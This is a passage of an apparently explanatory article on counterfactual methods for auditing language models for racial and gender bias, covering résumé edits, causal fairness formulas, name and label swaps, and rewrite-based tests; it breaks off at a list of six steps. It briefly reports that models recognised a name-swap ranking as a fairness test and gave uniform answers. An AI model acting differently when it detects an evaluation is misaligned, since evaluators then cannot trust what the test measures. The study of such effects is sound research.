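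Both designs make sense because they answer different questions. Putting both people in skirts compares a woman who dresses as people expect with a man who doesn't, while putting the woman in a skirt and the man in a suit compares two people who both meet expectations. Mossé and colleagues conclude that a feature should vary with an attribute only if it is part of that attribute, but that an experimenter may still hold such a feature fixed to get the comparison she cares about. Keeping both people in skirts therefore doesn't commit her to the view that dress has nothing to do with gender.

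Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues faced this choice with the job phrases in their salary study. Their main experiment varied the phrases with gender, so it could show how the model treats typical men and women, provided that their résumés really do differ in this way. The follow-up held the phrases fixed, so it shows how the model treats men and women who describe their work identically.

An evaluator can make such choices explicit in five steps:

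1. Describe both applicants in one sentence, for example "a Black and a White graduate of the same university with the same work history".
2. List every feature of the prompt that conveys the attribute or that tends to differ between the groups.
3. Mark each feature as varied or fixed.
4. Give the reason for each choice, and say whether it is factual or moral.
5. Check that people who fit the edited prompt exist.

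For a résumé study of race, the list might look like this:

| Feature | Choice | Reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Varied | Readers infer race from it | Factual |
| Street address | Varied | Segregation ties it to race, and employers shouldn't use it | Factual and moral |
| University | Fixed | Graduates of the same university deserve the same treatment | Moral |
| Years of experience | Fixed | They predict performance, and employers may rely on them | Factual and moral |
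| Membership in a Black student association | Varied, to another student group | Under a White-sounding name it would fit very few people | Factual |

Another evaluator might vary the university too, to compare typical Black and White applicants. Her result would include the effect of attending different universities, so the two numbers would probably differ even if both evaluators did their work correctly. Without the lists, a reader might think one of them had made a mistake.

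Testing can settle many of the factual entries. An evaluator can ask people or models which race a name suggests, and population data can show how many people fit a résumé. She can also test whether the model interprets a fixed feature differently depending on the attribute. Dembroff and colleagues recommend counterfactual tests for this purpose, though they otherwise distrust them as tests of discrimination. For example, if changing only an employee's sex changes how an employer reacts to a skirt, the employer judges skirts by what he expects of each sex.

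They also describe a case that such a test would miss. An employer fires men and women alike for being emotional and caring at work, because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. Changing an employee's sex would not change the decision, even though the employer's ideas about sex explain it. Similarly, a model might give lower scores to any résumé that mentions caring for others, whatever the applicant's name, so swapping names would not reveal the penalty. Varying the phrase would reveal it, but not whether it arises because the model associates caring with women.

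The moral entries cannot be tested. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) asks why researchers compare Greg with Jamal rather than Katie with Claire. Suppose a model favored Katies over Claires by as much as it favored Gregs over Jamals. Both experiments would be equally sound, but only the preference for Gregs over Jamals would suggest racial discrimination, because of what those names mean in a society with a history of racial inequality. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar point about an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes is unfair, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent.

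One further counterfactual question is empirical, but no edit to a prompt can answer it. Mossé and colleagues borrow an example from Dembroff and colleagues about Oona, who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, which changes her category, or if society had different norms about childhood, which changes the category itself. For race, the second question is how an employer would treat an applicant if being Black meant something different. An evaluator can change the applicant's details in a prompt, but the model learned what the names and schools mean from text that people wrote in this society. To answer the second question, the evaluator would need a model trained on text from a different society.

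## Changing the person or changing the record

Swapping the name on a real applicant's résumé shows whether the model would have answered differently if the record had carried another name. People who ask about discrimination often want to know whether the model would have answered differently if the applicant had been of another race or sex and had lived the life that would have followed. These two questions can have different answers for the same model and the same applicant.

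### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known formal version of the question about the person comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair to an individual if it would be the same in a world where she belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, U the background factors that nobody recorded, and Ŷ(a) the predictor's output when A is set to a. The predictor is *counterfactually fair* if, for every combination of x and a, every output y and every other value a′,

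P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides start from the same facts about the same person. On the right-hand side, features that depend on A may change, and everything else stays as it was. Computing that side requires a structural causal model and three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from Pearl:

1. *Abduction*: infer the noise U from the record.
2. *Action*: set A to the other value.
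3. *Prediction*: recompute whatever depends on A, using the same noise, and then the output.

In an invented example, A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and a person's education is E = 2 − A + U. A woman has A = 1 and E = 3, so her U must be 2. Setting A to 0 gives E = 2 − 0 + 2 = 4. A predictor that outputs 0.5E would then give her 2.0 instead of 1.5, so it isn't counterfactually fair. But if an evaluator changes A to 0 in her record and leaves E at 3, the prediction stays at 1.5 because the predictor doesn't use A.

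The opposite can also happen. Suppose a second predictor outputs 0.5(E + A), which makes up for the education that members of the disadvantaged group lost.

| Predictor | Her actual output | Record edited (A = 0, E = 3) | Person changed (A = 0, E = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5(E + A) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The second predictor is counterfactually fair but fails the record test. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by color alone, it overcharges that group. In a linear model, it can correct this by using race along with color to work out how aggressive a driver is. An auditor who edited only the race in the insurer's files would see the price change and might report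 discrimination.

The researchers also tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. In their causal model, race, sex and an unobserved variable, knowledge, influenced grades and entrance-test scores. A predictor that used only the inferred knowledge had a root-mean-square error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for one that used everything. A third predictor, which used the earlier grades and test scores but not race or sex, had an error of 0.894, and its predictions still shifted when the researchers changed a student's race in the causal model. These results assume that the causal model is correct, since the researchers used it to generate the alternative students.

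### Counting only some routes

Counterfactual fairness treats every route from the attribute to the decision as unfair, which is often too strict. In the Berkeley admissions case, Kusner and colleagues, unlike Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, would accept a higher rejection rate among women if it arose only because women chose more competitive departments, a choice Kusner and colleagues attribute to the applicant's free will. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) therefore proposes a narrower test, under which a decision is fair if changing the attribute along only the unfair routes would not have changed the decision.

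Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues explain the computation in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) using the example of a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities. Those opportunities affect the test score through the applicant's preparation, and also directly, for instance through access to test coaching. The college might accept the effect through preparation but object to the direct one.

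As an invented numerical example, let E now stand for opportunities, with the same equation as before. Let preparation be M = E, the test score be T = M + E, and the college's rating be 0.5T.

| Routes along which race changes | M | E, as it enters T directly | T | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.0 |
| All | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Only the direct route from opportunities to the test | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |

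The objectionable route accounts for 0.5 of the full gap of 1.0. No applicant could match the last row, because it sets her opportunities at 3 for preparation and at 4 for the test. Even someone who could change an applicant's race at birth would never observe a rating of 3.5.

Judging every route separately is tedious, so *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) labels variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that the attribute influences in a way we accept, such as choice of department. A *proxy* is one that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a name. A skeptic objects to every route that doesn't pass through a resolving variable, while a more trusting observer objects only to routes that pass through a proxy. For the second approach, the paper recommends intervening on the proxy because an intervention on race or gender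 is hard to conceive. This is close to editing the record, except that features that depend on the proxy may also change.

All these methods require someone to say what the alternative person is like. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, and asks who his white counterpart is. The counterpart could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there if we add the school's own gap between Black and white students, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby if we add the national gap. Both gaps are real, so the facts alone don't determine which to use. The essay concludes that people first judge which outcomes are unfair and then draw the causal diagram to match. That may well be true, but a diagram at least lets critics identify the arrow they reject.

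Even if people agreed on the routes, the criterion wouldn't be a good rule for admissions. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies that meet causal fairness criteria are almost always worse than some available alternative, even for people who want both more graduates and more diversity. Under one prominent definition, the college must admit everyone with the same probability. These results are a reason not to impose such criteria on a system, but an evaluator can still use them to measure one.

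### When in a life the change occurs

Kusner and colleagues describe an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific changes "at a particular time", and the answer depends on that time. If A changes before the woman in the first example goes to school, her education becomes 4, but if A changes after she graduates, her education stays at 3 and the first predictor's output stays at 1.5. When the change comes just before the decision, the question about changing the person becomes very similar to the question about changing the record.

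Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, consider several points in hiring where the change could be placed, including entry to college, the first reading of the résumé, the interview and the final decision. Suppose interviewers give women unfairly low scores, and the firm hires strictly by score. An analyst who places the change at the final decision holds the scores fixed and finds no discrimination, while one who places it before the interview lets the scores change and finds substantial discrimination. Similarly, *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) points out that an arrest comes after the police officer perceives a suspect's race but before the prosecutor does, so an analyst can hold the arrest fixed when studying the prosecutor but not when studying the officer.

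Placing the change at a late moment, as Greiner and Rubin propose, lets researchers hold more of the record fixed. But Rahmattalabi and Xiang say that researchers then cannot detect any discrimination that came before that moment.

The earliest moment anyone proposes for the intervention is conception. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) observes that everything in the record then comes after the treatment. This may be manageable for sex. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) counts biological sex among the attributes randomized at birth, so a comparison of men and women resembles an experiment in at least one respect. Race is harder to handle because, as *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) notes, a child's race at birth is correlated with her family's education, economic position and neighborhood. The child's race didn't cause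 any of these, so a comparison of racial groups mixes their effects with those of race. Kusner and colleagues suggest treating the mother's race as a protected attribute too. That helps with the statistics, but the alternative life then begins at least a generation earlier and is even harder to describe.

### Whether race can take another value

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that the second of the three steps makes sense for social categories. To suppose that Nora, a Latina applicant, had been white, we need an account of what race is, and they consider three:

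- Race is a set of inherited biological traits. The change is then easy to state, but they regard this account as scientifically outdated and harmful.
- Races don't exist, in which case there is nothing to change.
- Race is socially constructed. On the version they discuss, the concept is worth keeping for the sake of fighting injustice, and they think it arguably can't vary apart from that purpose.

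The method therefore seems to need the biological account. A second objection is that many imaginable worlds contain a white Nora, and there is no neutral way to decide which is most similar to ours. Two causal models can disagree about whether she would have been admitted. *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* likewise finds that using different accounts of a social group systematically changes the calculated effects.

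Kasirzadeh and Smart misdescribe counterfactual fairness when they say it assumes everything else about the individual stays the same. That describes an edit to the record, whereas Kusner and colleagues let everything that depends on the attribute change, as education does in the example. Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a stronger objection when they ask how anybody knows which features depend on the attribute.

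The philosopher Sara Bernstein gives the strongest reply to the first objection in *Social Dependence*. It can be true that if a driver had not been Black, the police would not have pulled her over, but it is plainly false that the tulips near Lakeshore Drive would have bloomed sooner. Bernstein argues that we can tell such claims apart even if being Black is essential to the driver, meaning that she could not have been otherwise. If Bernstein is right, Holland's worry about identity doesn't make such claims empty.

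Bernstein also argues that a socially constructed category can be a cause. Money is socially constructed, yet spending it causes people to receive goods. Supposing that someone had been of a different race doesn't require a biological view of race either. When we ask whether people would have called Barack Obama "articulate" if he hadn't been Black, we imagine him with lighter skin, but we also vary his name, the way he presents himself and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago.

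I find it hard to see what is left of the first objection after this.

The second remains, because Bernstein offers no general rule for ranking the alternatives. A rough idea of the driver's other life is enough to judge the claim about the police, but a predictor needs an exact value for E.

Kusner and colleagues fall back on the claim that experiments with names intervene on the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what they perceive as race. Bernstein gives a better reason why perception can't always stand in for a person's race. A Dalit woman in India has limited marriage prospects because she was born into her caste, and her birth also explains why others perceive her as Dalit. If a system reads only a file, intervening on perception raises the question about the record again.

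### What running the system can settle

The claim that the first predictor would have given the woman 2.0 instead of 1.5 assumes that her education would have been 4, which testing the predictor can't establish. It also assumes that the predictor outputs 1.5 for an education of 3 and 2.0 for an education of 4, which anyone with access to it can check.

Models that fit the same data about society can imply different counterfactuals. Suppose U is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 in both groups. A rival model keeps E = 1 + U for the disadvantaged group but has E = 4 − U for everyone else, so the people who would get the most education in one group would get the least in the other. Under both models, education is equally often 1, 2 or 3 in the disadvantaged group and 2, 3 or 4 outside it. Even an experiment that assigned A at random would produce the same data under both. But under the rival model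 the woman's education would have been 2, and the first predictor's output would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.0. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable.

The second predictor outputs 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 equally often in both groups. It therefore satisfies *demographic parity*, the condition that outputs have the same distribution in each group, which an evaluator can check from data without a causal model. But the predictor is counterfactually fair only under the first causal model. Under the rival model, the woman's output would drop from 2.0 to 1.0. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion. The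 example supports the 2024 paper, at least for claims about individuals.

Researchers are still extending the method. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) applies causal fairness to racial differences in the time to death after admission to intensive care, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) still uses the three steps. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) changes the first step by recovering only part of the noise and redrawing the rest, because chance events, such as a neighbor distracting someone from her homework, need not recur in the counterfactual. Evaluators face a similar choice when they decide whether to reuse a language model's random draws.

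Much of the recent work deals with not knowing the causal model, because full causal graphs are rarely available (*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, 2026). One option is to report a range, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does, using recidivism scores as its example. For the woman above, the range for the first predictor would be 1.0 to 2.0, since the data allow her counterfactual education to be 2, 3 or 4.

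Another option is to use many graphs, as Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, so they use an algorithm to search for plausible ones in resampled copies of the data. They then compute each person's counterfactual under every graph found and report how much the results vary. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, they detect well-known biases with high confidence, even with few assumptions about which variables can cause which.

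That confidence depends on the algorithm. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three other search algorithms on the same dataset. One found a direct route from sex to income and several indirect ones. Another found a direct route from sex but none from race. The third could establish a fully directed route only from marital status. Resampling shows how stable one algorithm's answer is, but it gives little evidence of whether a different algorithm would agree. Zanna and colleagues recommend accepting "unresolved" as a legitimate finding and warn against concluding that race has no effect just because an analysis found no route from it.

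An evaluator of a language model can report the two parts of the claim separately. She can write a résumé for each of the three Gregs, state the assumption behind each, and run the model on all three, instead of choosing one white counterpart for Jamal. If the model rates every Greg above Jamal, the choice among them matters little. If it rates only the Greg with a 3.9 above Jamal, the result depends on whether Jamal would have had a 3.9 if he were white, which she can't learn by running the model again.

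## Writing the edit: labels, names and rewritten text

An evaluator who gives Jamal's white counterpart a 3.9 GPA must still indicate in the application that he is white. She can name him Greg, state his race, change the clubs he belongs to, or have another model rewrite the whole application. The model being tested receives only the finished text, so any other difference between the two applications is also part of the treatment.

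| Edit | What else may change | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "a Black applicant" | The prompt draws attention to something that most applications leave unsaid | Does the model answer differently when someone tells it the attribute? |
| A name | Apparent class, age, religion and nationality; how common the name is; how many tokens it takes | Would this application do better under another name? |
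| Pronouns and gendered nouns | The sex of relatives and partners; the fit with names that stay the same | Does the answer depend on the gender of the person in the text? |
| An affiliation, such as a college or club | Prestige, region, field, useful skills | Does the model react to details that remain after someone removes the name? |
| A full rewrite by another model | Tone, length, spelling, level of detail | Does the answer depend on a quality spread over the whole text, such as warmth? |

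### Labels and affiliations

Changing a label is the easiest edit to describe exactly. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used such edits to test a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model on the scores. They kept each answer identical and changed only the race or gender stated in the question. The reward model scored the same answer higher when the stated race was white in 69.0 percent of comparisons, and when the stated gender was male in 73.8 percent. Since the answers were identical, the wording of the question must explain the difference in scores.

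However, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded more favorably to an explicit demographic label than to the same signal conveyed indirectly in the text. The study also found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. A model could therefore pass a test that uses labels but still treat people worse when it infers their race from how they write.

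A short label can convey more than one thing. "Mrs." marks an applicant as both a woman and married. When Keita and colleagues compared résumés that used "Mrs." with ones that used "Ms.", the salary gap between men and women differed by $570 for GPT-3.5 acting as an ordinary recruiter. The choice made no significant difference for their other four models.

Adding affiliations to applications can test whether removing names is enough to prevent bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges in the same cities and of broadly similar standing. When the prompt also described the hiring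 company, the models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges.

So removing the names did not make the applications neutral. It is less certain that the models were responding to race, because, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, a college may also suggest prestige, region or academic focus. The race comparisons by Keita and colleagues have a similar problem. Their Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions each mention a language, which an employer might simply see as a useful skill.

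### What a name conveys

Names look more natural than labels because nearly every application has one, but people infer more than race from them. Keita and colleagues cite work by Crabtree and others showing that names also signal education, income and citizenship. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) reports that people rate Hispanic names as much more foreign, and somewhat more working-class and less Republican, than White-sounding names. Names can also suggest age and religion. Most American readers would probably guess that Mildred is older than Madison, and that Mohammed comes from a Muslim family.

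Class is especially hard to separate from race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) takes its first names from the Boston and Chicago résumé experiment and classifies them by the education of the mothers who chose them, relative to other mothers of the same race. In one racial group, 11 of 18 names fell in the highest quarter and none in the lowest. In the other, none of 14 fell in the highest quarter and two in the lowest. An evaluator who reuses these lists to vary race therefore also varies class.

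She could try to fix this by choosing Black-sounding names that are common among educated mothers. But *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes research by the sociologist Michael Gaddis in which people associated such names less strongly with a race. The fix therefore weakens the signal of race as well as class. If the gap shrinks after she changes the names, she can't tell whether the model had been penalizing apparent poverty or the new names no longer signal race to it.

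In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested how the names in their benchmark were perceived and found the same entanglement. The names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived social class varied with race. They conclude that their benchmark measures a response to everything a name conveys, which seems to be the strongest conclusion that a test using only names can support.

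None of these associations has to affect a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a surname to an elite university. The link is evidence that the model associates the name with status, but the model might still ignore the name when choosing whom to interview. Surveys of name associations therefore give an evaluator possible explanations for a gap, and she needs further edits to choose among them.

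The distinction can also matter in court. *What's in a Name?* (2024) notes that most audits of this kind, which vary a name and not race itself, are poorly suited to showing disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their race). A gap between names may still be evidence of disparate impact, because the names correlate strongly with race.

### Names as strings of characters

Two names that suggest different races or sexes also differ in spelling, in how often they occur in training text and in how many tokens they take up. When a model responds to a name, an evaluator may assume that it responded to the person's apparent race or sex. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) examined this assumption in ColBERTv2, a search model.

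Search models of this type represent every token in the query and in each document as a list of numbers, called a vector. For each query token q, the model finds the most similar document token d, and it adds up these best matches to score the document:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Because the score is a sum, Kong could split any change in it among the words of the query and see opposing changes that the total hides. One query was "Who is an experienced doctor?", and the two documents were professional profiles identical except for the name, Neha or Jasmine. Neha's profile scored 2.47 and Jasmine's 2.72. The word "doctor" matched Neha's profile better than Jasmine's by 0.011, but "who" matched it worse by 0.030.

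Kong paired 60 first names in 120 ways and combined every pair with 33 professions and 14 profile templates. This gives 55,440 tests, but they are far from independent because they share names and templates. Function words such as "who" and "is", together with the question mark, changed 1.44 times as much as "experienced" and the profession. This pattern could be a sign of bias, since "who" is used to ask about a person. To check, Kong ran a smaller set of tests that replaced other things.

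| Replacement | Average change, as a share of the score | Change in function words relative to content words |
|---|---|---|
| One name with another | 11.4% | 1.39 |
| A name with an invented string, such as Zephyrox | 13.7% | 1.59 |
| One number word with another | 1.5% | 1.40 or 1.61, depending on the templates |
| One adjective with another | 3.4% | 1.17 |
| One institution with another | 4.7% | 0.92 |

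Replacing a number produced the same pattern as replacing a name, so the pattern isn't specific to identity. An earlier draft concluded the opposite because of two programming errors. The score changes were far larger for names than for numbers, but meaningless strings changed scores at least as much as names did. This doesn't rule out bias, because an invented string such as "Zephyrox" also leaves the profile without a recognizable human name. Five replacement pairs of each kind are also too few to show that names and invented strings have equal effects.

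Kong also tried to use the other 59 names to predict each name's effect on the function words. Race and gender labels together predicted about 11 percent of the variation, and gender alone predicted 14 percent. Short sequences of letters predicted 13 percent, and letters and labels combined predicted 19 percent. Spelling and social meaning overlap, since many women's names end in "a", so we can't tell from these figures which one the model uses. The number of tokens seems to matter less. The model splits 44 of the 60 names into more than one piece, but adjusting for this only reduced the variation accounted for by group labels from 35 to 33 percent.

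These results come from one search model, which Kong ran in a nonstandard way, so the figures may not apply to chatbots or hiring tools. But anyone with a name audit can use the same method, adding invented strings and changes to other words to see whether the supposed sign of bias appears there too.

### Why hiring audits disagree

Recent audits of language models in hiring have reached different conclusions. The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested tended to favor women's names and Black-sounding names, and ten of 12 favored women significantly, by up to 5.80 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps in favor of Black and female applicants, of up to 12 points. The models that Keita and colleagues tested favored men, and those that Vohra and Ravikiran tested favored no group reliably.

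Some of the disagreement comes from different versions of the treatment. The clearest evidence is in the follow-up by Keita and colleagues, which separated the name, honorific and pronouns from the phrases describing the applicant's work. With GPT-4o-mini playing an ordinary recruiter, the male name, honorific and pronouns lowered the estimated salary by 0.41 percent, which was not statistically significant. The phrases they had written for men raised it by 1.03 percent, and the two together raised it by 0.62 percent. For the same model, an audit that changed only the name, honorific and pronouns would correctly have found no reliable difference, while one that changed everything would correctly have reported a bias toward men.

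This explanation doesn't cover every case. In the same follow-up, a male name, honorific and pronouns raised a DeepSeek model's salary estimates by 1.47 percent. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favored women by 2.12 points when deciding whom to invite to a phone screen. Both results came mainly from names, but they concern different decisions, and a model could well invite more women and still suggest lower pay for them.

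The result also depends on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks used real IT résumés and told the models in several ways not to discriminate. With short prompts, the four open models they tested showed racial gaps of less than about 2 points. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

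Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity in Meta's description, an obvious possible cause of the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The name swap was the same throughout, so its effect must depend on the surrounding text, and an average over short prompts is weak evidence about a product that uses long ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote 40 names into each of 12 applications in hiring, lending and medical triage, and sent 40,726 requests in all. In hiring, the rates of "yes" answers for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.35. This is good evidence that any average gap was small on those applications, but we can't infer from it what the same models would do with Meta's description in the prompt.

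Vohra and Ravikiran's choice of names may also have affected their result. One of their five models was Qwen3.5-397B, which favored Black-sounding names by 1.04 points in the test by Gao and colleagues. The two teams used different lists of names and different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that they did not measure how strongly the names signaled race to each model, so some of the names may have been weak signals. Running both lists on the same applications would show whether the names explain the difference.

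### Swapping words by rule

Evaluators can change the gender in a text without changing names by swapping pronouns and gendered nouns. Demir and colleagues needed to do this automatically for every answer a model produced during training, so they wrote a fixed rule that replaces "woman" with "man", "mother" with "father", "Mr." with "Ms.", and so on. For race, the rule swaps "black" and "white".

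Even this is difficult in English because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his". The rule chooses based on the neighboring words, turning "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" into "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it." It leaves quotations, code and a list of phrases such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine" unchanged. Applying the rule twice restores the original text, so repeated use can't gradually make the prose warmer or longer.

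The rule's weakness is that it doesn't account for which person each word refers to. It turns a man's advice to his son into a woman's advice to her daughter, which changes two people when the evaluator may have wanted to change only one. It also leaves names unchanged. In the rental application, a rule that swapped "husband" and "wife" would turn "Daniel lives with his husband, Mark" into "Daniel lives with her wife, Mark." A model might react more to the confusion in that sentence than to anyone's gender.

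The rule for race is narrower. It can change "a Black entrepreneur" to "a White entrepreneur", but not a name, a neighborhood or a dialect. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could handle names and work out which person each word refers to. They decided against using one because of the cost and the risk that it might introduce demographic changes of its own.

Other languages require more changes. In Spanish, making *el programador talentoso* (the talented programmer) feminine also changes the article and the adjective, giving *la programadora talentosa*. For *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), Amini, Pimentel and colleagues wrote a program that follows the grammatical links in a sentence and changes every word that has to agree. The results are grammatical but not always plausible, as in "The man gave birth to 6 babies."

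That sentence is acceptable in their study of how models represent grammatical gender. It would be useless in a test of medical advice, where a good model should react to it. Demir and colleagues therefore had a language model sort their 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether the attribute ought to matter. It labeled 1,737 pairs as needing equivalent answers and 379 as needing different ones. For the other 466, either seemed reasonable. The researchers say these labels rest partly on judgments about what people are owed.

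### Rewriting the text twice

Tone, complexity and helpfulness are spread over a whole text, so no list of word swaps can change them. An evaluator can instead ask a language model to rewrite the text to make the sentiment negative, for example, and change nothing else. But the rewriter usually changes other things too. It may fix typos or tidy the formatting, and the evaluator then attributes the effect of those fixes to the change in sentiment.

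Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. If the original text has the attribute, the rewriter removes it, then rewrites the result to put it back. The evaluator compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so both texts in the comparison have the rewriter's spelling and formatting.

To see why this can work, suppose a text's score is a + b, where a depends on the attribute and on features that the rewriter never alters, and b depends on the features it may alter by accident. Then:

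- original − first rewrite = (effect of the attribute) + (b of the original − b of the first rewrite)
- second rewrite − first rewrite = (effect of the attribute) + (b of the second rewrite − b of the first rewrite)

The last bracket averages to zero if the rewriter's accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. The bracket for the single rewrite generally doesn't average to zero, because the original text never went through the rewriter.

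Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. In one example, a reward model gave the misspelled original a score of −7.6. The first rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

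The proof requires that the rewriter's accidental changes not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score add to the attribute's effect without changing it. Fixing typos easily meets the first condition, because GPT-4o nearly always fixes them.

Rewriting is less promising for race and gender. Keita and colleagues cite a 2023 study that documented gendered language in reference letters written by language models. Suppose a rewriter adds the word "caring" whenever it changes a letter about a man into one about a woman, and removes the word when it changes the letter back. The two rewrites would then differ in that word as well as in gender, and more rewrites wouldn't fix this. For gender, a word-swap rule with someone checking the names is probably safer.

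The instruction to the rewriter is also part of the treatment. Reber and colleagues note that the instructions "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" lead to different rewrites and so change different attributes. An evaluator should publish the instruction with the result.

### Checking an edit

Before relying on an edit, an evaluator should check that both versions convey the intended attribute. In tests by Keita and colleagues, models rarely identified the White versions as White and identified only 48 percent of the Native American versions correctly. These two groups also received the lowest average salary estimates, while the Asian versions received the highest. The researchers suggest that this order may partly reflect how clearly each version signaled that the applicant belonged to a minority.

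A researcher can test the plausibility of the pairs by reading a sample of them and by asking the model what the request was for. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking, the models described the task as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, without being asked. They ranked the four applicants equally every time, but they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties can't show how the models treat race. When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed stronger and weaker applications, the models described the task as a fairness test only 2 percent of the time and no longer gave every applicant the same rank.

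The remaining check is whether several versions of the edit give similar results. Using many names helps, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group. Using different kinds of cue helps more, because a name and a college are unlikely to have the same side effects. Karvonen and Marks found that both cues shifted decisions toward Black applicants, which makes race a more credible explanation than it would be with names alone.

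If the versions disagree, the evaluator should first check that they appeared on the same applications. In a further test, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, and the new wording at first seemed to shift the models' ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and White names in that test had appeared on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01 points.

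## Separating the attribute's effect from sensitivity to any edit

Every edit changes a prompt's wording along with the attribute, and models often change their answers when only the wording changes. To measure how often, Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical exams, and left out questions where the patient's gender mattered clinically. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1 percent when they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone.

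The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who ran only the gender swap could truthfully report that it changed one diagnosis in seven, and most readers would conclude that the model diagnoses men and women differently. A larger version of the model, however, changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the rewording, a small but statistically significant difference.

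### Matching a paraphrase to the edit

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a *baseline edit*, a change to the input that shouldn't matter. The two edits need to be about the same size. In a test on 100 medical prompts, GPT-5.2 wrote paraphrases that changed between 5 and 60 percent of the tokens. As the paraphrases changed more tokens, a small Llama model went from changing 6 percent of its answers about home care to changing 14 percent. A gender swap that alters 3 percent of the tokens would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that alters 20 percent.

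Their procedure has six steps:

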